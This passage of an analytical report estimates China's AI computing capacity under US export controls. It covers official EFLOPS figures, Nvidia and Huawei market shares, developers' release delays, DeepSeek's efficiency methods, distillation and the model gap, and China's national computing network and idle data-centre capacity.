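Even so, China's share of company-owned compute has probably not risen. Adding 880,000 from Huawei and at most about 90,000 H200s to the 1.1 million from the end of 2025 gives about 2.1 million. Nvidia alone is adding about 23 million to the world's 20 million in 2026, so China would own less than 5% even after nearly doubling its stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country has to increase its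 purchases that quickly to keep its share of new chips. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

### The official figure of 2,185 EFLOPS

China's government publishes a total for "intelligent computing capacity", its term for AI computing. The total reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations a second. Xinhua does not say how many bits the numbers in these operations have, but Tao reports 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 and labels that figure as 16-bit. A 177% increase on 788 gives about 2,183, so the two figures almost certainly belong to the same series, which would make the 2026 total 16-bit too.

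An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, without the sparsity shortcut. The conversion is therefore

2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

If officials had added up 8-bit speeds instead, the result would be half as large, about 1.1 million. The 2.2 million figure would also be too high if data centres reported speeds with sparsity.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gave an official figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit performance, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That total is plausible because it is only somewhat below independent estimates, which are ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips in China and the two million that Epoch AI's figures suggest.

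The growth is harder to explain. From June to December 2025 the official total rose by 802 EFLOPS, or about 810,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than all the Ascends ChinaTalk counts since early 2024, which come to about 700,000. It is also far more growth than the research firm IDC expected. According to Tao, IDC projected a total of only 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year. Data centres may have been installing chips they had bought earlier, including H20s from the rush that spring. Officials may also have started counting more facilities, in which case part of the 177% increase would come from better reporting rather than new chips.

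It is also unclear whether the total includes small installations, older graphics cards or smuggled chips. Local governments have a reason to report high numbers, since Beijing has encouraged them to build somewhat ahead of demand. The total measures capacity at peak speed, so it doesn't show how much of the equipment is in use or whether the chips are in clusters large enough to train a big model. A country can have a large total spread over many sites but few places to train the largest models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, which has up to 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment. They expect it to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

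### How Nvidia could lead with Huawei ahead

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2025 at 55%, but Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia that year as China's leading source of AI computing power. Both can be right, because chips differ so much in speed. ChinaTalk's count of legal sales up to the end of 2025 shows the difference:

| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
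|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.93 million | 441,000 |
| Huawei | 1.25 million | 701,000 |

Nvidia sold about 61% of the combined number of chips from Nvidia and Huawei, but Huawei supplied about 61% of the combined processing speed. More than three-quarters of Nvidia's chips were H20s, which are slow. Huawei's lead is only in rated speed.

These are totals over several years, while Wang's 55% covers only 2025. That year Nvidia sold China $4.6 billion of H20s before the April licence requirement and very few afterwards. Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined revenue was about 38%, close to the brokerage Bernstein's estimate of 40% for the whole market. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, almost all of them Nvidia's. At about $31,000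 each, they would be worth $8.7 billion and would raise Nvidia's share to 64%. Wang's 55% could therefore include some smuggled chips, or cheaper Nvidia cards that Epoch AI does not count.

The measures for 2026 agree more closely. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise to $12 billion, and the *Financial Times* reported that it was on course for the largest market share. The research firm TrendForce had projected that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the market for high-end chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. These shares cover only new sales. Chinese developers still have the Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years, so Nvidia's share of the chips in use will shrink more slowly than its share of sales.

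### What China would have without the controls

China would probably have much less compute than the United States even without US export controls, because American companies spend far more. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. American developers also have more revenue to spend on chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly ten times as much from AI as the top six Chinese companies do.

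But the controls may also reduce spending and revenue. A company that cannot buy the chips it wants may invest less, and one with too few chips to serve its customers earns less. TIME reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company but the chip bans were. DeepSeek had unusually secure funding, so his experience may not be typical. Chip prices partly support his claim. Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the processing speed of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price. A Chinese company could therefore get about as much speed for its money from Huawei as from Nvidia, as long as Huawei had chips to sell.

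One way to estimate the effect of the controls is to assume that Chinese customers would have kept their earlier share of the market. About 15 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were neither Google's own chips nor Huawei's. If Chinese customers had bought 10% to 20% of these, the share of A100s they bought, they would have 1.5 to 3 million. They legally bought about 460,000, so the controls would have reduced their legal purchases by roughly 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

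The net loss is smaller, because smuggling and rentals provided about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count. At the low end of the calculation, the controls barely reduced the compute that Chinese companies could use by the end of 2025, though companies paid more for it and owned less of it. At the high end, the loss is about a million H100-equivalents. It would be larger if Chinese companies would have rented many of those chips even without the controls, or if their share of the market would have grown during the AI boom. It would be smaller after accounting for Amazon's chips, which are included in the 15 million but were designed for its own data centres and would not have been sold to China.

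Orders are better evidence of what companies would buy today. By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, worth about $54 billion at $27,000 each. Epoch AI puts the cost of Nvidia's GB200 systems at under $50,000 per chip, so the same money could have bought at least 1.1 million Blackwells, or about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Including Huawei's output, China would have gained about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in the year instead of roughly one million. Even the higher figure is less than a sixth of what Nvidia is producing worldwide. On this estimate, the restrictions explain much of the gap between China's supply and its own demand, while differences in spending explain most of the gap between China and the United States. However, companies that expect rationing often order more than they need, so $54 billion may overstate what they would buy.

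*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, an Institute for Progress study by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, estimates a much larger possible effect. With no American exports and no smuggling in 2026, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the United States would acquire less than four times as much. In the most aggressive case, in which other American companies also sold comparable chips to China, China would acquire 1.1 times as much as the United States. This figure is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast, because Chinese buyers would have to spend on a scale close to that of American buyers, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year.

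A more careful estimate would start from each Chinese company's investment budget, work out how many chips it could have bought at ordinary prices, and cap the result at what manufacturers could have supplied. It would then subtract the smuggled chips, rentals and Ascends that companies would no longer have needed. Researchers could test the assumptions by comparing Chinese purchases before and after a rule change with purchases in a country the change did not affect. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 would suit this test because it took effect almost overnight, but the results would cover only a few months because by August Beijing was discouraging purchases too. Any estimate for later periods has to assume how many American chips the Chinese government would have let in.

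## What scarcity has done to Chinese AI developers

A Chinese developer has to divide its chips between serving users, training its next model and running experiments to find out which designs and training methods are worth using on a large scale. A company with 10,000 chips might use 5,000 to answer requests, 3,000 to train its next model and 2,000 for experiments. If it lost 2,000 chips and took none from the service or the training run, it would have none left for experiments. Customers would notice nothing for months, but the company would learn little that could improve the model after next. If it took the chips from the training run instead, a run planned for two months would take six. If it took them from the service, users would face limits, slower answers or higher prices.

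Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to next-generation research. His account fits what other companies have said and done, though an engineer has reasons to ask for more chips in public.

### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

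Tencent's statements about chips have changed with its supply. In May 2025, a month after the United States blocked the H20, its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. By that November, Tencent was lowering its spending plans for the year because it could not get enough AI chips. A year later it reported capital spending of 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in one quarter, up 527%, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). The increase is so large partly because Tencent had bought so little in the same quarter of 2025.

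On 18 November 2026, two days after the United States announced its rule on data centres abroad, Lau warned that Tencent's next Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the rule was a setback for every developer in China. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, expected no effect on the cloud business, because it mainly runs inference and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Both statements are forecasts, and Mitchell had a clear interest in reassuring investors about revenue. Lau's is somewhat more credible because it was less welcome to shareholders, although it also gave Tencent an excuse in advance for a late model.

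Tencent has also acted on the rule. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the call, quotes Mitchell as saying that Tencent was withdrawing from some computing contracts it had already paid for. The company had been buying capacity quickly. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments. It had therefore paid about 86 billion yuan (roughly $13 billion) in advance, mainly for compute. In one quarter it went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan to net debt of 13.7 billion.

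Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned on 19 November that the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032 and reduce its capital spending somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% the following year, after 53% in the latest quarter. ifeng's *阿里三季度财报* (2026) reports that Wu also said demand for compute still exceeded supply. His comments on capacity, spending and revenue are forecasts, and a company that lowers its targets early is less likely to disappoint investors later.

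Wu was more optimistic about Alibaba's own chips, but accounts of the call differ. Ganglani quotes him as saying that chips from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head could already fully support training very large models. According to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, he expected them to reach that point by the first quarter of 2027, though Alibaba was already using them to train its next Qwen model. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it benefits if investors think well of the chips. T-Head's newest chips will not reach mass production until 2027 and 2028, so Alibaba has to find compute elsewhere for a year or more.

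The Japanese bank Mizuho, which ifeng cites, expected the American rule to delay Alibaba's cloud growth but thought scarce compute could support the company's prices and profit margins.

### Moonshot's and Z.ai's release dates

The most specific forecasts come from unnamed people at or close to two start-ups. One of them, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That loss may be partial or delayed, because the United States may license some rentals and existing ones can continue until February 2027.

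If every release took the same amount of chip time, a doubled interval between releases would mean that Moonshot had lost half of its training compute, but it probably stands to lose more. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Moonshot accessed the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that those chips were vital for training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. Moonshot must therefore expect to replace some of this capacity inside China or train with less.

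Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the late-October rental price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, that sum would have rented about 2,200 of the chips for a year.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th, when The Business Times published its report. One of the newspaper's sources partly blamed the delay on American companies' measures against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The November rule came too late to have caused the initial delay, but the source thought it could delay the release further.

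| Developer | Earlier schedule | Forecast after the November rule | Who made the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | New Hunyuan generation about every four months in 2026 | Next version will take longer | President, on an earnings call |
| Moonshot | Major release every six months | A year or more, if all overseas access ends | Unnamed people |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 in November 2026 | First quarter of 2027 or later | One unnamed person |
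| Alibaba | None given | "Too early" to know | Chief executive, on an earnings call |

Tencent previewed Hy3 in late April and Hy4 on 28 August, about four months apart. The Chinese commentary describes a two-month rhythm, but it counts previews and finished versions separately.

People at start-ups may want to persuade Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips, or may want to prepare investors for delays. As of early December 2026, no Chinese developer had released a model late or weak enough to show how the November rule had harmed it.

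### Queues, prices and service limits

Sales and prices are evidence of demand that depends less on what companies expect. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Huawei makes the chip with foreign memory that it can no longer restock, so the 910C could have sold out even with moderate demand. But Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers also raised their prices by 20% to 50% that year, which they could hardly have done if buyers had been scarce.

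Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the brokerage Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. He expected fierce competition for domestic compute, with Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba doing best because they had invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals, which could then decide how quickly the start-ups train their models.

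Rental prices were already rising before the November rule. Tencent's management said in the summer of 2026 that it could have resold, at a profit of over 30%, compute it had paid for a few months earlier. After the rule, prices outside China fell. The Business Times cites an index on which the rental price of a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving that market.

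Users have noticed shortages too. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks in February 2025, after its R1 model became popular, and then introduced discounts of up to 75% for use at night. In January 2026 Z.ai cut daily sales of new subscriptions to its coding service to a fifth of their previous level because the service had become slow at busy times. Both companies gave up revenue by restricting sales. But OpenAI and Anthropic also limited their services in 2025, although they had far more chips and faced no export controls. A service limit shows that demand has outgrown capacity, which a popular product can cause with or without export controls.

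Spending figures are similarly ambiguous. Alibaba's capital spending rose by 60% in a year, to 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports that the company attributed this partly to more expensive chip components, so some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more computing power.

Tencent's revenue from renting GPUs to others grew by more than 30% in the same quarter in which it paid billions in advance for compute. Commentary on its earnings call suggests that Tencent wanted its investment to earn money sooner and that more efficient inference had freed some capacity. Tencent seems to have had enough chips for running models but too few of the fast, well-connected ones needed for large training runs.

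### DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s

The best-known example of a Chinese developer saving compute is DeepSeek's V3, which came out in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, with their slowed links. According to the company's technical report, the training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours,

which is about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it does not show what it cost DeepSeek to find the methods that made the run so cheap.

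V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model that uses them all. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Because the links were slow, its programmers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 groups of cores, about 15%, to manage communication instead of doing the model's arithmetic. Faster links would have let them set aside fewer.

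The design reduces arithmetic more than memory, because all 671 billion parameters still have to be available. At one byte each, they need the memory of nine H100s or seven H20s. DeepSeek instead saved memory by compressing the intermediate results that a model keeps for every conversation. Its engineers reported in 2025 that V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per fragment of text, compared with about 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. A conversation of 100,000 fragments therefore takes about 7 gigabytes instead of about 52.

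### Newer models and Chinese chips

Later Chinese models extended these methods. In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental version, V3.2, that examines only about 2,000 earlier fragments of text in detail to produce each new one. In a text of 100,000 fragments, it skips about 98% of the detailed work, although a simpler component still has to scan the whole text to select the fragments. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half at the same time.

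Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, while GLM-5.5 was still delayed. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, though Z.ai has an obvious interest in making that claim. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.4 would fit on ten H100s, while a model with three trillion parameters would need 38. Z.ai is still working on GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, so it evidently does not regard better design as a substitute for size.

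Tencent's Hy4 Flash costs 95% less to use than its Hy4 model. Mitchell said the number of text fragments a given set of GPUs could produce had risen dramatically within months.

Moving to Huawei's chips has been easier for inference than for training. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips and met persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascends for inference. By November 2026, vLLM Ascend, a free program for running models on Huawei's chips, listed support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. This shows that developers can run the model on Ascends, but not how fast it runs or which chips DeepSeek used to train it.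 If Alibaba trains its next Qwen model entirely on T-Head chips, that would be much stronger evidence that Chinese developers can train large models without Nvidia.

### Does scarcity help?

Some observers conclude that the controls have backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient. The most systematic evidence comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers shifted their attention, relative to other researchers, towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and adapting them by changing only a few parameters. The paper also measured how often developers forked public code for language models, meaning that they copied it to work on it. Around major American policy events, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects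 associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones.

The difference is clear but small in absolute terms, since 0.143 a week is one extra copy every seven weeks. The study also cannot separate the effect of the controls from other causes, and its conclusions are worded cautiously. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, which gave Chinese companies good reason to study low-cost language models whatever chips they could buy. Beijing had also been promoting open-source software for years.

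DeepSeek's work to cope with slow links between chips is better evidence that a restriction can cause a particular invention, because the company would not have needed that work with H100s. But part of it only made up for a limit that American developers did not face.

The opposing argument treats efficiency as a multiplier:

useful compute = chips × efficiency.

Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute and a Chinese one has 20. If the Chinese developer doubles its efficiency and keeps the method secret, it has the equivalent of 40 units, and the American developer has 2.5 times as much compute instead of five times. If it publishes the method, as DeepSeek usually does, the American developer can use it too and has the equivalent of 200 units. The ratio is then five to one again, and the gap has doubled from 80 units to 160.

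How much this matters depends on what the compute is for. In training, each further improvement tends to require multiplying the compute, so the ratio between two developers' compute matters most, and a method that both use barely changes their relative positions. In inference, a company mainly needs enough capacity for its customers. A method that doubles the output of each chip may let a Chinese company serve everyone who wants to use its model, and the company benefits almost as much even if its American competitors use the method too. This benefit is large, because more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026, according to an official estimate that Tao cites.

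Scarcity also makes efficiency harder to achieve, because developers need chips to test new methods. The company with 10,000 chips that gave up its experiments would be the least able to look for better methods, despite having the strongest motive to find them. An American laboratory can test many more ideas and also adopt whatever its Chinese rivals publish.

Scarcity has probably directed Chinese research towards saving compute and memory, but there is little evidence that Chinese developers are better off for it. Their behaviour suggests they are not, since Tencent borrowed to buy compute and Moonshot went abroad for Nvidia's Blackwell chips even after DeepSeek had published its methods.

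### The gap between American and Chinese models

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months, counting how long a Chinese model took to match a score that an American model had reached on a set of tests. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2026 researchers at DeepSeek put the gap at about three to six months in internal discussions, according to Parekh's account of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. The DeepSeek figure is an informal estimate by well-informed competitors, so the two figures do not prove that the gap has narrowed.

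The DeepSeek researchers thought that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, also puts the gap at up to nine months, a figure that probably comes from the same discussions. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert quoted by Tao, says the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. His admission is somewhat more credible because it appeared in a state-run newspaper that otherwise stresses China's progress.

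A gap of three to six months is much smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Assume that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute, roughly China's position relative to the United States even with rented and smuggled chips, would then catch up with today's best model after

ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years.

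Assuming a threefold annual rate, a delay of three to six months corresponds to a difference in compute of only 1.3 to 1.7 times. A slower rate would imply an even smaller difference, which would make the puzzle greater.

Part of the answer is that a Chinese developer can concentrate its compute on one model, while American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. Another part is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. An American model's answers reflect some of what it learned in expensive training, so a Chinese developer that trains on them benefits from chips it never had. Anthropic and OpenAI began to act against distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that the newest American models now put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

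Many Chinese developers also got around the controls, so their models do not show what can be achieved under them. Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the compute in China, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3 depended on rented Nvidia chips abroad. If such a model comes close to its American rivals, it may be because the controls had gaps rather than because chips do not matter.

The gap also doesn't show how much of it the controls caused. Chinese models could trail American ones because their developers lack money, data or experienced researchers, and American companies may have better models that they have not released. If both countries' models improve quickly, the gap in months can stay the same while the difference in what the models can do grows.

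The effects also take time to appear. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after Nvidia had to stop selling the H800 to China, so V3's success is weak evidence of what the October 2023 rule did. Most models that developers train without overseas chips will appear from mid-2027 onwards. Even then, the effects of the November rule and the action against distillation will be hard to tell apart, because the two came within three months of each other. Comparing companies may help. Alibaba has its own data centres and chips, while measures against distillation presumably affect both Alibaba and Moonshot. If Moonshot's releases slow much more than Alibaba's, the loss of rented chips would therefore be a likely cause.

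## China's national computing network and how pooling works

Moonshot and other Chinese companies that may lose their rented chips abroad could look for unused ones at home. To make this possible, the Chinese state is building a national integrated computing network, which is meant to connect the country's data centres so that customers can find, buy and schedule capacity through a common system. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) compares the goal to using electricity by flipping a light switch. The comparison has limits because chips differ in speed, memory and software, while electricity is the same whichever power station it comes from. It is fairly easy to use an idle H20 in Guizhou to answer a question from a user in Shanghai, but much harder to add it to a training run in Beijing.

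### East Data West Compute

China's national computing network grew out of a project called East Data West Compute. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), written for the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, traces the project's history. The idea appeared in a March 2020 document from the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, and the province of Gansu started a pilot that September. The full project began on 17 February 2022. China had already built huge systems to move water, gas and electricity across the country, and the new project would send data from the crowded east to the west, where electricity is cheaper and the climate is cooler.

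The plan has eight hubs, which coordinate computing in their regions, and ten clusters of data centres within them:

| Hub | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

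Inner Mongolia shows why western China is attractive for data centres. According to Xinhua, renewable electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, outside air can cool servers for nearly ten months a year, and data take no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing. But electricity costs little compared with an AI chip. An H200 that draws its full 700 watts all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $310 in Inner Mongolia, not counting cooling and the rest of the server. If power in the east cost twice as much, moving the chip west would save about 1% of its $27,000 price each year, which is less than a western data centre would lose by leaving it idle for a few weeks.

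By June 2024, direct investment in the eight hubs had exceeded 43.5 billion yuan (about $6.4 billion). The largest investors included state-owned telecoms companies and private companies such as Huawei and ByteDance's Chinese business. The central government contributed money from its budget and from very long-term bonds.

### The "six networks" and the 2-trillion-yuan draft

In April 2026 China's leadership made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, alongside those for water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. Planners have also added three zones for coordinating computing with electricity, so officials now call the layout "8+10+3". In these zones and elsewhere, developers plan data centres together with wind farms, solar plants and storage, and sometimes connect them directly.

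The physical links are well advanced. 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), a report on an NDRC press conference that June, counts 145 trunk fibre-optic cables around the hubs at the end of 2025. The delay between any two hubs, and between each province and the hubs, was under 20 milliseconds, a target the government had set for new data centres in 2021. Xinhua adds that by June 2026 more than 70 high-capacity routes linked hubs and major regions, and the government had approved 17 regional nodes to connect local data centres.

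The largest reported spending plan is still a draft. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NDRC was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. According to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, the plan would connect scattered facilities into one network by 2028. Two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of the network, and Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology.

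That would average $59 billion a year, more than three times what Alibaba plans to invest in AI annually, but less than a tenth of what the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend in a single year. If none of the money went on buildings or cables, $59 billion would buy almost five million chips at the roughly $12,000 that Chinese customers paid for an H20. That is over three times as many chips as Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

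Official statements since June have confirmed the programme without confirming this budget:

| Date in 2026 | Official statement | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The NDRC says market forces will be decisive | No budget |
| 31 July | The NDRC says it is drawing up a plan for each of the six networks and cites an estimate of 4 trillion yuan for computing | Planning still under way |
| 11 September | The State Council, China's cabinet, discusses the computing network | No plan approved, no budget |
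| 23 October | A national plan for digital technology repeats the goal of building the network | No budget reported |

The estimate of 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) is about double Bloomberg's figure, but the two probably measure different things. 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, attributes the estimate to unnamed institutions, and the NDRC's spokesman presented it as an opportunity for private investors. He also said companies make most of the investment in computing, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026). The estimate therefore seems to cover all potential spending, including on data centres that Alibaba or Tencent would build anyway.

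The September meeting is the best available test of whether Beijing had adopted the draft. According to the official summary, 新华社's *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施，积极推进关键技术和装备研发应用*, the cabinet "studied" work on the computing network but "reviewed and passed" new rules for charitable foundations. If it had approved a 2-trillion-yuan plan, the summary would probably have used "reviewed and passed" for that too. The October plan, summarised in 第一财经's *国家信息化“十五五”规划：加快构建全国一体化算力网，推动算力、电力、网络协同发展* (2026), calls for faster construction and better coordination with the power grid. So there is no public sign that Beijing has adopted the draft as Bloomberg described it, though it could approve the money in stages or without an announcement.

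The 2028 date is more credible than the sum, since it resembles an older official schedule. In January 2025 the National Data Administration, which coordinates much of the programme, planned trials until 2026, infrastructure in large and medium-sized cities by 2028 and a largely complete system by 2029. Connecting data centres by then is realistic, but getting them to share work will take longer.

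### Three stages of pooling

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, set out the path to shared computing at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026:

| Stage | What the network does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Records the country's computing capacity in one database, updated in real time | About 70% complete |
| Limited scheduling | Assigns tasks within a company or among companies that have agreed to cooperate | The next five years |
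| Free movement | Moves tasks among many providers without the user knowing where they run | One or two decades |

An official count from the following month supports the 70% figure. 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that the authorities were monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS (1,450 EFLOPS) of AI computing power at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. That is 66% of the national total for June 2026 and 77% of the total for March. The report specifies 16-bit precision, which also makes it more likely that the national total uses the same measure.

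A register is useful because officials have not known exactly what computing resources the country has. 林 (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, lists scattered facilities, unclear totals, slow monitoring and weak cooperation between regions as continuing problems. But a registered chip may be busy, or its owner may not want to rent it out. Customers also need to know about more than a chip's speed. For example, running a model with 750 billion parameters requires enough memory across chips with fast links, access to them for long enough, and software that works on them.

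Government bodies have built separate systems. The industry ministry runs the China Computing Platform, which connected ten provincial platforms by August 2025 and has since been extending to all 31, according to *全国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* (卢, 2026). Its online market has more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 providers and about 2,000 products. These figures don't measure how much computing the users buy. Lin says nationwide monitoring has been achieved and scheduling is the next step.

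The NDRC and the National Data Administration have a separate test platform for monitoring and scheduling. More than 20 organisations that schedule computing joined it in August 2026, which marks the start of Gao's second stage. A third system, the national supercomputing internet, has a core site in Zhengzhou with 60,000 Chinese AI chips. If they were all Ascend 910Cs, they would match the processing speed of about 46,000 H100s, enough for a large training run at that site alone.

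At the June press conference, the NDRC's spokesman described progress more cautiously than the slogans about "one network" do. He said that the technology and the arrangements for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs, and that problems remained in coordinating data centres with the power grid, including over prices.

### How much capacity is idle

Pooling adds no chips, so its benefit depends on how many existing chips are idle and good enough to be useful. Hanso reports the most specific figures, which are findings from May 2025 by the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association. Only 34% to 41% of racks (the cabinets that hold servers) were in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, below the 60% target in the government's 2021 plan.

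Hanso also cites a March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* report that many new AI data centres stood unused. Struggling property investors had funded them, and local officials had built them to collect subsidies. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that some local governments had rushed to build without a clear plan for who would use the capacity. Some targets were hardly credible. Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, yet its Zhongwei cluster aimed for 800 by 2027. That would equal about 810,000 H100s, nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

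These reports are good evidence of wasted buildings but weaker evidence of idle AI chips, because an unused rack may hold no servers. Many data centres in western China mainly stored data, which led Chinese analysts to rename the project "East Data West Storage", and Zhongwei mostly rented out rack space for work that needed little computing. A cluster that raised its rack use from 38% to 60% by filling empty racks would first need more servers.

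The reports also date from before the worst of the shortage. By October 2026 sellers were asking three times the previous year's price for a server with H200s, and buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. An owner with idle H200s would have good reason to rent them out or sell them, so the chips that are still idle are more likely to be old, slow, hard to program or spread across small sites. Zhongwei has tried to prevent further waste by rewarding builders only once they have found customers and installed the equipment.

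### Sending a whole job to another site

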